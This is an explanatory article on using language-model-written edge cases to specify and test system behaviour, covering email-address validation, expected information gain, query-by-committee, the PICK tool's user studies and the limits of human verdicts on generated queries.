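# Edge cases written by language models, for testing and specifying how a model should behave

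## What an edge case is, and its two uses

An edge case is an input for which it is hard to say what a program should do, or on which the program is likely to go wrong. Programmers have long collected edge cases, and language models can now write them on request. People use them to work out what they want from a system and to test whether the system does it.

Suppose someone building a sign-up form wants a checker for email addresses and tells a colleague that a valid address has "letters, an @ and a domain". The colleague then types in ann+news@example.org. The description doesn't settle whether the checker should accept this address. On a strict reading it should not, because a plus sign is not a letter. But the form's owner may only have been describing what an address usually looks like. The description also leaves out digits, and the owner would presumably accept ann2@example.org.

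The plus sign is deliberate. Many mail services treat the text between the plus and the @ as a label, so mail for ann+news arrives in Ann's ordinary inbox, where she can sort it. Murchison (2008) set out this split into "user" and "detail" in an internet standard, *Sieve Email Filtering*, and the pattern that W3C (2012), the main standards body for the web, gave for email fields in web forms accepts the plus along with many other symbols. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *One Email, Many Faces*, found that 11 of the 28 mail providers they tested delivered mail with such suffixes. But Cloudflare's sign-up page refuses every address with a plus in it, and Microsoft's accepts only letters, digits, dots, hyphens and underscores before the @. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 question people about what a valid address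 looks like, and one participant accepted subdomains and underscores but not plus signs.

### The basic terms

A *case* is one concrete input or situation, such as an email address, a user's request to a chatbot, or a short moral scenario. A *verdict* is a person's judgement of what should happen in one case. It can be a yes or no, or it can come with conditions. In experiments by Li and colleagues, one participant had no real objection to someone stealing a loaf from a large corporation to feed a family, but did object if the thief did it to get back at the corporation.

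A *specification* defines how a system should behave. It can be a written rule, a description, a set of cases with their verdicts, or a mixture of these. One kind used for chatbots is the *model spec*, a published document in which a developer sets out how its language models should behave.

"Letters, an @ and a domain" is also a specification, though a thin one, because several rules fit it if it is read loosely, such as accepting only letters, accepting letters, digits and dots, or accepting whatever W3C's pattern matches. Each is a *candidate rule*, one of several that fit what the person has said so far. An *edge case* is a case on which plausible candidate rules give different answers.

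This has a close formal counterpart in Jha and Seshia's *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), which studies programs that learn rules from examples and treats a rule as the set of inputs it accepts. Suppose the learner has a rule *c* that fits the set *X* of accepted examples so far, meaning *X* ⊆ *c*. It can then query a second program, the oracle, for a different rule *c′* with *X* ⊆ *c′*. If one exists, the oracle returns *c′* and a "distinguishing input" *x* that belongs to exactly one of the two sets, written *x* ∈ *c* ⊖ *c′*. If *c* is "letters only" and *c′* is W3C's pattern, ann+news@example.org is a distinguishing input.

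The definition includes the word "plausible" because many implausible rules also fit the examples. A rule that accepts every normal address except bob@example.org fits any set of examples that doesn't include Bob's address. If such rules counted, every address that nobody had yet ruled on would be an edge case. Jha and Seshia exclude such rules by fixing in advance the class of rules that the learner may search. Nobody can write down everything a person might have meant by a sentence, so for specifications in ordinary language plausibility remains a matter of judgement, and some cases barely qualify as edge cases.

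A string is therefore an edge case only relative to a specification. Once the form's owner has decided to accept plus signs, ann+news@example.org is no longer one. A more exact specification can also create new edge cases. An owner might decide that the form should "follow the standard", but published rules for email addresses differ. Reschke (2009) quoted a draft of HTML5 in which the editors called their own email rule a "willful violation of RFC 5322", the standard for the format of messages. They thought that standard was of no practical use for web forms, partly because it permits comments and quoted strings. RFC 5322 allows "ann lee"@example.org, including the quotation marks and the space, but W3C's pattern does not match it. That address is an edge case for an owner who wants to follow the standard, while the plus sign is not, because both rules permit it.

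### Rare, disputed or broken

People use "edge case" to mean at least three things: a case that rarely comes up, a case on which reasonable interpretations differ, and a case on which a system fails. These often overlap, which is probably why people use one phrase for all three, but a case can fit any one of these meanings without fitting the others.

An email address like wolfeschlegelsteinhausen@example.org is rare, but it is not an edge case. It consists of letters, an @ and a domain, nobody would dispute that it is valid, and even the simplest checker accepts it.

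A checker whose author assumed that the last part of a domain has two or three letters will reject ann@example.info. That is a bug, because .info is an ordinary ending and the address is valid on any sensible reading. Real websites have had similar problems. UASG (2017), a group that works with ICANN (the body that coordinates domain names) to get software to accept all valid addresses, tested more than 1,000 sites and found that they accepted addresses with long endings less often than those with short ones.

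Services differ on how to treat ann+news@example.org, but this doesn't mean that a checker has failed, because there is no right answer until the owner decides. Such addresses are not necessarily rare. Wu and colleagues collected 2.1 million addresses from GitHub and npm, two sites where programmers share code, and classed 14.48% of them as aliases, meaning variants that lead to the same inbox as a base address. That figure includes added dots and changed capitals as well as plus labels, and Gmail ignores dots, so a plain first.last@gmail.com presumably counts. Programmers are also not typical customers. The share of plus addresses on an ordinary mailing list is probably a good deal lower, but the figure still makes it unsafe to assume that an address on which services differ must be rare.

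The same distinctions apply to requests to a chatbot. For example, a chatbot for school pupils might be instructed to help with homework but not to do it for them. A pupil who asks in Faroese for a hint on a geometry problem is making a rare but clear request, and the model may well answer it properly. A request to explain long division is very common, and if the model gets the arithmetic wrong, anyone can see that it failed without consulting the instructions. But if a pupil pastes in an essay and writes "fix my grammar", the instructions can be read either way. Fixing the grammar could count as help, like a spell-checker's, or as doing the homework, if grammar is part of what the teacher set.

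From here on, an edge case is a case of this last, disputed kind, whether it is common or rare and whether or not any system gets it wrong. We use this definition because disputed cases need a person's judgment, while we can find out how often a case occurs by counting and whether a system fails on it by running the system. The looser usage is hard to avoid, even in research. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for edge cases, their prompt gave username@example.com as an example, though it is an ordinary email address that leaves little to dispute.

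### What an edge case is not

A *typical case* is frequent and undisputed, like ann@example.org. Typical cases usually make up most of the *use distribution*, which is the set of cases a system receives in practice, each weighted by how often it occurs. They belong in any set of tests because a checker that fails on them is useless however well it does elsewhere, but we can learn little from them about what the owner meant.

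Software testers have long tested values at and around limits. One participant questioned by GPT-4 wanted at most 128 characters before the @. A tester would try names of 127, 128 and 129 characters, because programmers can easily write "less than" when they mean "at most". These are called *boundary values*, and nobody disputes that the 128-character name is allowed and the 129-character name is not. Boundary values require a quantity with a cut-off, so a plus sign in the name can't be one. If the participant had wanted names that are "not too long", there would have been no exact boundary to test, and a 60-character name might have been an edge case.

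A *counterexample* shows that a particular rule is wrong, so identifying one requires a right answer to compare the rule with. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026), language models guessed regular expressions (compact patterns for strings, such as W3C's email rule) from strings marked as in or out. After each guess, a second program that had the target pattern returned some of the strings on which the guess and target differed, and the model tried again. On the hardest problems in two test suites, the models solved 38.1% and 74.1% this way, compared with 3.2% and 38.9% with ordinary prompting. The models could also reflect on their guesses and repair them, so the counterexamples may not account for all of the improvement. If W3C's pattern is the target, ann+news@example.org is a counterexample to the guess "letters only",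 but it can only be an edge case until someone has chosen a target.

An *adversarial input* is one that someone picks in order to make a system misbehave or to get something from it that its owner does not mean to give. Wu and colleagues traced 139 npm accounts to a single Gmail address. Someone had activated them all within ten days, using variants of the address with plus labels and changed capitals, and had published 3,904 spam packages from them. The addresses were validly formatted, so a format checker would have been right to accept them. The problem was whether to count two addresses for one inbox as one customer or two, which a format checker does not decide.

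### Specifying and testing

Write *f* for the wanted behaviour, a function from cases to right outcomes, and *g* for what a given system does.

In specification, *f* is unknown. Only the person can supply *f*(*x*), and often only after seeing *x*. *Elicitation* means getting from a person the information needed to predict what they want, including on cases they have not judged. Descriptions alone can mislead. One participant wrote that an email address should end with .com or co.uk, but later accepted user@domain.edu. Jha and Seshia describe what is in effect elicitation by cases alone, for use when a full specification is missing or takes too much work to check against. The learner finds an input on which two remaining rules differ, asks for the correct answer, discards the rules that the answer contradicts, and repeats. It runs a complete check only when one rule is left. The method assumes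 that every answer is correct, which is reasonable when another program supplies the answers but less so when a person does.

In testing, the tester already has *f*, the intended behavior, at least on paper, but doesn't know *g*, the model's actual behavior. The tester looks for inputs *x* where *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*). Comparing the two is trivial for a checker that outputs yes or no. A chatbot's reply is harder to grade, so testers often use a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's response against a specification.

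The registration page of X, the social network, shows why the choice of test case matters. Wu and colleagues reproduced code from the page. Its error message rules out any address with a plus sign, which can serve as the specification. However, the pattern that triggers the message matches only a plus sign followed by digits and then the @. So ann+1@example.org triggers it but ann+news@example.org does not, and plus addresses from several providers did get past the form. A tester who tried only ann+1@example.org would have found nothing wrong. To tell which of the two rules the program follows, a tester needs an address that the rules treat differently, such as ann+news@example.org.

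The same edge case can help specify a rule and test whether a checker follows it. Suppose the owner of a form is choosing between two plausible rules for email addresses, and only one of them allows ann+news@example.org. If the owner accepts the address, that decision becomes part of the specification. It also provides a test, which a checker fails if it rejects the address.

A case written for testing can also become useful for specification. Suppose a tester sends "fix my grammar" to the homework chatbot, gets back a corrected essay, and cannot tell from the instructions whether that is a fault. The test has no result until someone decides whether the chatbot should have corrected the essay, so it has exposed a gap in the specification.

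When the same case both specifies and tests a behaviour, a pass may mean only that the model can repeat a verdict from its instructions or training data. A similar case that the model has not seen, such as lee+shop@example.org, is a fairer test of whether it learned the rule.

### Why a language model writes the cases

None of this strictly requires a language model. Earlier methods took their cases from an existing collection or calculated them, and both sources have limits.

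*Pool-based selection* means choosing the next case from a pool of existing examples, so it requires such a pool. Li and colleagues worked in three domains: news articles, email addresses and the ethics of stealing bread. They could try pool-based selection only on the articles, for which there was a dataset of 160,000, because they had no ready pool of examples for the other two.

Calculation works where the inputs have a formal structure. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the second program can find counterexamples because a regular expression can describe the difference between two others, and standard software can compute it. No one can calculate how two readings of "help with homework, but do not do it for them" differ.

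Using a language model as the *generator*, the model that writes the cases, gets around both limits. Li and colleagues did this in their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE). They gave GPT-4 a short description of the task and a transcript of the cases and verdicts so far, and asked for the "most informative edge case" that would add to them. They used the same prompt, with a few phrases changed, for articles, bread and email addresses. The participant rejected one of GPT-4's email addresses, user.name+alias@example.co.uk, which is similar to Ann's. To another, user@subdomain.example.com, the participant answered "sure" and remarked that it looked a bit weird.

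In the regular-expression experiments, guess and target are certain to differ on every string that the second program returns, because the program computed it that way. GPT-4's cases come with no such guarantee. GPT-4 was guided only by the words "most informative", with no explicit list of candidate rules and no measure of how far a verdict would narrow them. Li and colleagues suggested explicit measures of uncertainty as a next step. Such a prompt also does nothing to tie the cases to the use distribution, so a batch of them may not be *representative*, meaning that its make-up may not match real use closely enough for the conclusion that someone wants to draw from it.

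## What makes one case more informative than another

Statistics has an older definition of "most informative", the phrase Li and colleagues used in a prompt. In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed measuring an experiment by how much we should expect its result to reduce our uncertainty about what we are studying. This measure is now usually called *expected information gain*. If the experiment is showing someone a case, the result is their verdict, and we are studying which candidate rule they have in mind. An *informative case* is one whose verdict we expect to rule out many of the remaining candidate rules.

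### What a verdict is worth

The measure is built on *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty. If someone will accept a case with probability *p* and otherwise reject it, the entropy of their verdict in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

This is 1 bit when both verdicts are equally likely, as with a coin toss, and 0 when the verdict is certain. Now write *x* for the case, *y* for the verdict and *p*(*r*) for the probability that *r* is the right rule. The expected information gain is

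EIG(*x*) = *H*[*p*(*y*; *x*)] − Σᵣ *p*(*r*) *H*[*p*(*y* | *r*; *x*)].

The first term is our uncertainty about the verdict before we ask. We calculate it from the average of the rules' predictions, weighted by how probable each rule is. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the right rule, because the person might misread the case or make a mistake. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the rule, which is how much we can expect to learn about the rule by asking.

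*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula and an equivalent one, which is the entropy over the rules before the verdict minus the average entropy over them afterwards. The version above is often easier to compute because there are only a few possible verdicts, while there may be many rules.

Suppose the owner of the sign-up form has one of four rules in mind for the part before the @, and we think they are equally likely. The first allows only letters and digits, the second also allows dots, the third also allows dots and plus signs, and the fourth allows anything. If the owner never makes a mistake, the second term is zero, and the gain depends only on how the address divides the rules into those that allow it and those that don't.

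| Address | Rules that accept it | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| ann@example.org | all four | 0 bits |
| ann.lee@example.org | all except "letters and digits" | 0.81 bits |
| ann+news@example.org | "plus signs too" and "anything" | 1 bit |
| "ann lee"@example.org | only "anything" | 0.81 bits |

The equivalent formula, which subtracts the average remaining uncertainty from the initial uncertainty, gives the same result. Four equally likely rules amount to 2 bits of uncertainty. There is a one in four chance that the owner rejects ann.lee, which leaves one rule and no uncertainty. Otherwise three rules remain, which is log₂ 3 or 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits. Asking about ann.lee could settle everything at once, but it is still the weaker question because the owner will probably accept the address, which eliminates only one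 rule.

These values change after every verdict. Once the owner has accepted the plus sign, asking about the dotted address would gain us nothing, because both remaining rules allow dots, while asking about the quoted address would now gain us a full bit. The values also depend on the starting probabilities. If we were 90% sure at the start that the owner wanted to allow plus signs, asking about ann+news would gain us only 0.47 bits.

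### Query by committee

A much older method gets most of this benefit without calculating entropies. In *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues analysed a program that receives a stream of inputs, such as the addresses people type into a form. For each input, the program picks two rules at random from those that fit every verdict so far, and requests a verdict only if the two rules disagree on the input.

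If a fraction χ of the rules accept an input, that input will prompt a question with probability 2χ(1 − χ). With the four email rules, the probability is 0 for ann@example.org, 3/8 for ann.lee and 1/2 for ann+news. Inputs that divide the rules evenly are therefore the most likely to prompt a question. Freund and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of rules, the program's prediction error falls exponentially with the number of questions if the average question yields at least a fixed amount of information.

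It matters that the inputs in this method come from real use. Freund and colleagues give an example in which a program has to learn two hidden numbers between 0 and 1. Each test input concerns one of the two numbers, chosen at random, and the program must predict whether that number lies above or below a given value. A program that writes its own questions could keep halving the range of the first number forever. Each question would provide a full bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give, but the program would learn nothing about the second number and would keep making mistakes on it.

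A language model that invents cases can have a similar problem. It could ask many questions about what may go inside quotation marks in an email address, and each could be informative by the formula, even if most of the addresses that trouble the form's owner contain plus signs. Expected information gain measures progress towards identifying the rule, which is not quite the same as progress towards getting most real cases right.

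### When people make mistakes

Suppose the owner gives the wrong verdict on ann+news one time in five, perhaps because they aren't sure what the plus sign is for. The two verdicts are still equally likely before we ask, so the first term is still 1 bit. But even if we knew the right rule, we would be uncertain about the verdict by *H*(0.2) = 0.72 bits, so the gain falls to about 0.28 bits.

Dots are more familiar, so suppose the owner errs on ann.lee only 5% of the time. The chance of acceptance is then 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725, which has an entropy of 0.85 bits. Subtracting *H*(0.05) = 0.29 leaves about 0.56 bits. The question about the dot is now twice as informative as the one about the plus sign, even though the plus sign divides the rules more sharply.

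The order changes only because the error rates differ. If the owner erred 20% of the time on both addresses, the plus sign would still be more informative, at 0.28 bits compared with 0.21 for the dot. If the error rate for the dot is 5%, the plus sign remains more informative until its error rate reaches about 9%. At a 50% error rate, the verdict provides no information, and neither does a verdict on a case that the person has no way of answering.

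Many methods leave out the second term and look only for the case whose verdict is hardest to predict. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate how this can go wrong with a program that is trying to learn a person's taste in films. The person's favourite ice cream flavour is very hard to predict, so by this standard it is an excellent question, but the answer is no help in learning which films they like. Including the second term takes almost no extra computation, because both terms are calculated from the same language model predictions.

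In practice, nobody knows how often a particular person will misjudge a particular address. A language model's estimate may reflect what the model itself tends to misjudge more than what the person does.

### Asking for a case or computing one

We can ask a language model for informative cases, as Li and colleagues did. We can also have the model propose possible rules and questions, then calculate which question best divides the rules.

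Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, compared the two approaches. The group included all four authors of GATE, and they called their new method OPEN. It predicts which news articles a person would rather read, and works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
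2. The program creates a collection of imaginary readers, each with a weight for every feature. The weights vary more for the features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. It considers every question that offers a choice between two options with two features each, and selects the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 puts this question into ordinary language, with an example article for each option.
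5. After the answer, the program gives more weight to the imaginary readers who would have been likely to choose the same way, and draws a new collection based on them.

The probability that an imaginary reader with weights θ picks option *a* over option *b* is σ(θ·φ(*a*) − θ·φ(*b*)), where φ lists an option's features and σ converts any number into a probability. A reader who likes both options about equally is nearly as likely to pick one as the other, and the formula gives a lower score to questions that would leave many readers this undecided.

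About 40 people tried each version. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose between articles in 15 pairs taken from the *New York Times*. OPEN made better predictions with its own questions than with questions GPT-4 had thought up from the same ten features. Only the way the questions were chosen differed, so this is fairly direct evidence that computing which questions to ask helps. The wording also mattered, as predictions were significantly worse when people saw the raw list of features instead of GPT-4's version of the question.

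When GPT-4 made the predictions, its open-ended questions, which people answered in their own words, did far better than either kind of two-way choice. In *LILO* (2025), a method that searches for the option someone likes best, a single written message could help the search more than 8 to 16 comparisons, mostly at the very start. A written answer can introduce a new rule, whereas a verdict on a case can only help choose among rules that somebody has already thought of. *GUIDE* (2026) combines the two by using both written statements and choices to change the weights on its imaginary users. It can also look a step ahead and ask a question that is less informative in itself if it sets up a better one.

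*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing questions for programming tasks, where each question is what the program should return for a given input. A model wrote several candidate programs and five test cases, and the researchers ran every program on every test to find the test that divided the programs most evenly. After four questions chosen this way, the model wrote correct programs more often than when it had come up with the questions on its own, without this selection step. The gap was smaller for more capable models. A correct reference program supplied the answers, and the researchers chose not to model human error.

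Choudhury and colleagues included the second term. They tested six language models on the game of 20 Questions, with 100 things to guess in each of three categories. The method has the model list possible answers, discard those that conflict with what it has already learned, propose questions, and predict the reply to each question for each possible answer. These are the success rates for OpenAI's GPT-4o:

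| How GPT-4o's next question was chosen | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote one when asked | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| It picked one from its own list | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Hardest reply to predict | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Highest expected information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The methods in the last three rows propose questions in the same way but differ in how they pick one. GPT-4o was evidently better at proposing good questions than at picking the best one. Discarding inconsistent answers mattered even more. Without that step, the full calculation succeeded on only 25% of the animals, because the model's candidates still included animals that earlier replies had ruled out.

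Choudhury and colleagues also had models ask five multiple-choice questions about a user's taste in films and then recommend ten films. The advantage was smaller than in guessing animals, and learning what someone wants is also harder to score. Using the full calculation to choose questions led to better recommendations than simply asking the model for questions, but choosing the question whose reply was hardest to predict did not. However, language models played the 200 users and also rated the recommendations.

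All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Given what Kobalczyk and colleagues found about stronger models, the gap is probably narrower today, but none of these studies show by how much. Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues did this in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025). They started with complete user profiles, removed the answers one at a time, and trained a model to ask the questions that would recover them. After this training, the model doesn't have to calculate which question to ask while it talks to a user.

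### PICK: cases computed from differences between rules

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool that computes what Jha and Seshia call distinguishing inputs and shows them to a person. It helps programmers who ask a language model for a regular expression and can't easily tell whether the result is right.

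The user describes what they want, and a language model writes about four candidate expressions instead of one. PICK groups any that match the same strings. It then computes strings that some candidates match and others do not, and shows the user two at a time. The user accepts or rejects each string, or says they are unsure.

If the user accepts a string, the candidates that match it get an upvote and the others get a downvote. If the user rejects it, the candidates that match it get a downvote and the others get nothing, so no candidate can win merely because the user rejected its rivals. Two downvotes remove a candidate, and the winner needs at least one upvote. When candidates differ on only one string, as *a\** and *a+* do on the empty string, a single downvote is enough to remove one.

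In one run the user wanted an expression for Unix file paths, and the model supplied four candidates, R1 to R4.

| String | Verdict | Candidates that match it | Total downvotes for R1, R2, R3, R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | accept | R1, R4 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| ../a/ | accept | R2, R4 | 1, 1, 2, 0 |
| /a | accept | R1, R4 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| // | reject | R1 | 2, 2, 3, 0 |

R3 goes out after the second string, R2 after the third and R1 after the fourth. R4 wins with three upvotes.

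If the user never made mistakes, the first two verdicts would have been enough, because R4 is the only candidate that matches both strings. The second pair guards against an error in either verdict. If the candidates were equally likely at the start and the user erred on 20% of strings, R4 would have only a 64% chance of being right after two verdicts. The string /a divides the candidates exactly as /a/a did, so it in effect repeats the question. This is a good way to catch an accidental error, but a user who misunderstands how paths work will probably get both strings wrong.

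Prasad and colleagues began with a limit of one downvote, but in early trials with regular expressions, many participants eliminated every candidate. Raising the limit to two reduced the share who did so by 27% on average, and by between 4% and 52% depending on the problem. The exact figures don't mean much, because the researchers ran these pilot rounds with ten people at a time while still revising the study. But we would expect a drop if people often misjudge single strings.

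PICK spends about a second looking for an informative string rather than searching for the best one, partly because its designers doubted that a perfect choice would help much when people's answers are unreliable. It also lets the language model suggest strings. For an expression that matches dates, 10-10-2012 might separate the candidates better, but 22-04-2012 makes it obvious which number is the day.

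### The three user studies

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on regular expressions, on access-control policies (rules about who may do what with which document) and on linear temporal logic, a notation for how a system may change over time. They recruited people online, and everyone in the first two studies had some programming experience. Each group had 50 people. One group chose from the list of candidates and could say that none was correct. The other two used PICK, one with the candidates in view and the other with them hidden. The table shows how many people got each problem right.

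| Problem | Chose from the list | PICK, candidates shown | PICK, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a's and b's | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

PICK did better on every problem. The difference was statistically significant for both PICK groups on the a's and b's, the dates and the accounting policy, and for one of the two groups on the times and the grading policy. The difference on the variable names and the technology policy could have been chance. Showing the candidates made no significant difference on any problem.

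The first problem shows how a single case can help. The task was to match strings of at least two letters with a *b* in every even position. Of the 50 people who chose from the list, 19 picked an expression that looks right but matches only strings of even length. The string *aba* exposes the mistake because it is valid but the expression rejects it. Even among the 13 people in this group who said they used regular expressions regularly, none solved both this problem and the one about dates.

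For temporal logic, the researchers compared 50 people who were not expected to know the notation with trained participants from two earlier studies. Using PICK, the newcomers got 56% of the answers right, against 43% and 44% for the trained groups. Most of the difference came from one of the three problems. The trained participants also had to write a formula themselves, while the newcomers judged examples and always had the correct formula among their candidates. The result suggests that people can recognise what they want without being able to write it down, but it doesn't show that PICK makes a beginner as good as an expert.

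The temporal logic study also shows that human error increases the number of questions needed. With 3, 7 and 9 candidates, perfect yes-or-no answers that divided the candidates evenly would need about 2, 3 and 4 questions. People who reached the right formula took a median of 8, 16 and 14, partly because a candidate needed four upvotes to win in these studies.

The studies compared judging examples with reading code; none compared more informative cases with less informative ones. The regular-expression study used an early version of PICK that stopped searching once it had strings that separated any two candidates. The benefit may come mostly from seeing concrete examples on which the candidates differ, and only a little from choosing the most informative ones.

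### When the right rule is missing

Expected information gain depends on the list of candidate rules. Suppose the owner of the sign-up form doesn't want digits in addresses. All four of our email rules accept ann2@example.org, so its expected information gain is 0 bits. But the owner would reject it, which would show that all four rules are wrong. The proof by Freund and colleagues has the same weakness, since it assumes that the right rule is among the candidates and that nobody makes mistakes. They called this their main unrealistic assumption.

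The dates problem tested what happens when this assumption fails, and about two thirds of PICK users correctly eliminated every candidate. They could do this because the candidates were wrong in different ways, so the strings that separated them also exposed their errors. An error shared by all the candidates would be much harder to notice. The two-thirds figure may also be slightly too high, because someone who votes carelessly can eliminate every candidate and be counted as correct. On the access-control problems, where a correct policy was available, people using PICK were two to four times as likely to eliminate every candidate as people choosing from the list. Still, ending up with no policy is often safer than ending up with a subtly wrong one, and PICK lets users revise their description and keep their earlier verdicts.

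A more varied list of candidates is less likely to omit the right one. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models tend to be overconfident about a handful of possibilities. Asking the model for variety helps. When Kobalczyk and colleagues asked for a "diverse, and representative" set of ten animals, their measure of variety rose from 0.46 to 0.57. They also found that treating all the sampled animals as equally likely worked better than using the model's own probabilities.

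### When nobody can compute the difference

PICK works only if software can calculate which cases one rule accepts and another rejects, and can then produce an example. Even SQL, the standard language for database queries, does not fully meet this requirement, because no program can decide in general whether one query's results always include another's. Query results can also be hard for a person to judge, because they may have to check a result against a whole table, whereas they can judge an email address at a glance.

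For an instruction in ordinary language, such as "help with homework, but do not do it for them", the best available substitute is to write out several readings of the instruction and have a language model predict whether each would allow a given request. Suppose two readings are equally likely, one that forbids any rewriting of a pupil's text and one that permits corrections. If the model puts the chance that "fix my grammar" is allowed at 5% under the first and 90% under the second, learning whether it is allowed gives about 0.62 bits of information about which reading is intended. "Make my essay better" is vaguer, and if the model gives 40% and 60%, the answer gives only about 0.03 bits.

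These numbers are invented, but a real calculation would rest on the same kind of prediction and would be reliable only if the model had understood both readings correctly. Kobalczyk and colleagues could run their candidate programs to see what they did, but for the animals they had to rely on the model to check its own suggestions, and the model needed more checking as the replies built up. An error in the predictions would put the wrong request at the top of the list, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

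## What a person's verdict on a case reveals

The people who tested PICK had set problems to solve, such as matching dates, so the researchers could mark their answers right or wrong. A teacher deciding how a chatbot should treat pupils has no answer key. The teacher's own verdicts are the main evidence of what the teacher wants, and the argument for trusting that evidence has four premises:

1. People can judge cases better than they can state rules.
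2. A verdict on a contested case rules out some accounts of what the person wants.
3. A generator can find contested cases that the person would not have thought of.
4. The person would stand by the verdict later.

If all of these premises are true, a person's verdicts on generated edge cases show what that person cares about, including things they could not have written down. Each premise is needed. For instance, if people could state their rules perfectly well, they could dictate them and skip the cases. And a verdict that the person would reverse next week reflects their mood, which a specification shouldn't depend on.

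### Two thefts of bread

Suppose a father with no money takes a loaf from a supermarket chain to feed his daughter. In another case, he takes the same loaf for the same reason from a bakery that one woman runs alone. A person says that the supermarket theft is acceptable and the bakery theft is not.

The supermarket verdict rules out "theft is always wrong", and the bakery verdict rules out "feeding a hungry child excuses any theft". Together they show that which shop the thief steals from matters to this person, at least when the thief's child is hungry.

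But the pair doesn't show why the shop matters. The person may think that losing a loaf hurts the baker but not the chain. Or they may think that large companies deserve the loss, or that the father should have asked the baker, who would probably have given him some bread. Each reason predicts both verdicts, but they predict different verdicts about a very rich baker, or about a baker who had already turned the father away. A further scenario could therefore distinguish them, though several finer reasons would probably still fit the person's verdicts.

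The text of the scenarios also differs in only one feature, but readers may imagine other differences. Someone who reads about the bakery may imagine a village where everyone knows the baker, and object to the breach of trust more than to the baker's loss.

The pair also doesn't show that the shop matters in other circumstances. We have learned that the person judges theft from a chain differently from theft from a bakery when the motive is hunger, but not whether they would do so when the motive is revenge. The participant in Li and colleagues' study who objected to stealing from a corporation out of spite might object just as much if the victim were a baker. Even two matching verdicts would not have shown that the shop is irrelevant, because the person might mind the bakery theft more, but not enough to condemn it.

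### Judging cases and stating rules

There is decent evidence that people recognise things they fail to state. The participant who wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk and then accepted a .edu address is one small example. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine people who build products with language models used EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks on a model's outputs. The model had to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in tweets, and the participants graded its outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down. One participant, who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, found rules that were missing from the model's instructions and doubted they could have worked out all of those rules from the instructions. Another, who had chosen criteria first, thought the tool should make everyone look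 at 20 examples before starting.

Several of the same participants distrusted their own grades on criteria such as word count, which people judge badly but a line of code can check perfectly. The premise fails for such criteria, and someone who wants replies of under 100 words does better to state that limit directly.

People may also know their own priorities better than the premise suggests. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and then give each idea an overall score. The researchers also said how much each quality mattered to them. A score calculated from these weights and each researcher's own ratings of the eight qualities strongly predicted the overall score for an idea that everyone rated twice. However, the ratings may account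 for most of the calculated score's accuracy, and even researchers who knew that originality mattered to them had to look at an idea to tell whether it was original.

So the premise seems fair for standards that are easy to recognise but hard to spell out. These probably cover most of what a teacher means by "help".

### Blurs between a 5 and a 7

A contested case eliminates candidate rules only if the person can give a usable verdict on it. *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle is Used*, published by Kevin Lang and Eric Baum in 1992, describes the best-known example of people failing to do so.

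They wanted to teach a program to tell handwritten digits apart, using an algorithm that Baum had designed. The algorithm starts with images of two different digits, say a 5 and a 7. Each image is a list of pixel values, so the program can mix the two lists in varying proportions to produce a series of images that fade from the 5 into the 7. Somewhere in the series the right label switches. The algorithm takes the middle image, finds out which label it should have, discards the half of the series that cannot contain the switch, and repeats. It then uses the switching point to place a flat boundary between 5s and 7s. If the answers are reliable, each one halves the remaining range, so asking about the middle image has high expected information gain.

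The algorithm had worked in Baum and Lang's earlier trials, where a computer supplied the answers. It learned artificial neural networks that labelled every query correctly. Some of these networks were so large that backpropagation, the usual training method, got stuck at about 90% accuracy after 150 hours of computing.

The algorithm did not work with people. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that it typically asked about something like a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people's answers were very inconsistent. (A *membership query* is a request for a verdict on one case, which the learner may invent.) Researchers usually describe the experiment this way, but *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) quotes a passage from the original paper that describes a slightly different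 procedure. Lang and Baum expected people to make mistakes if they had to label one flashed image after another. To avoid this, they let the person move through the images with a mouse and click on one that seemed to lie "right at the edge of recognizability", but this failed too.

Lang and Baum compared the result with five alternatives, and four did better. Three of these were standard methods that learned from additional labelled digits instead of queries. The fourth placed the boundary halfway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line joining them, and used no further human input. People's answers had therefore left the program worse off than this simple guess would have. Only a randomly tilted boundary through the same midpoint did worse. Lang and Baum concluded that the question was beyond human competence.

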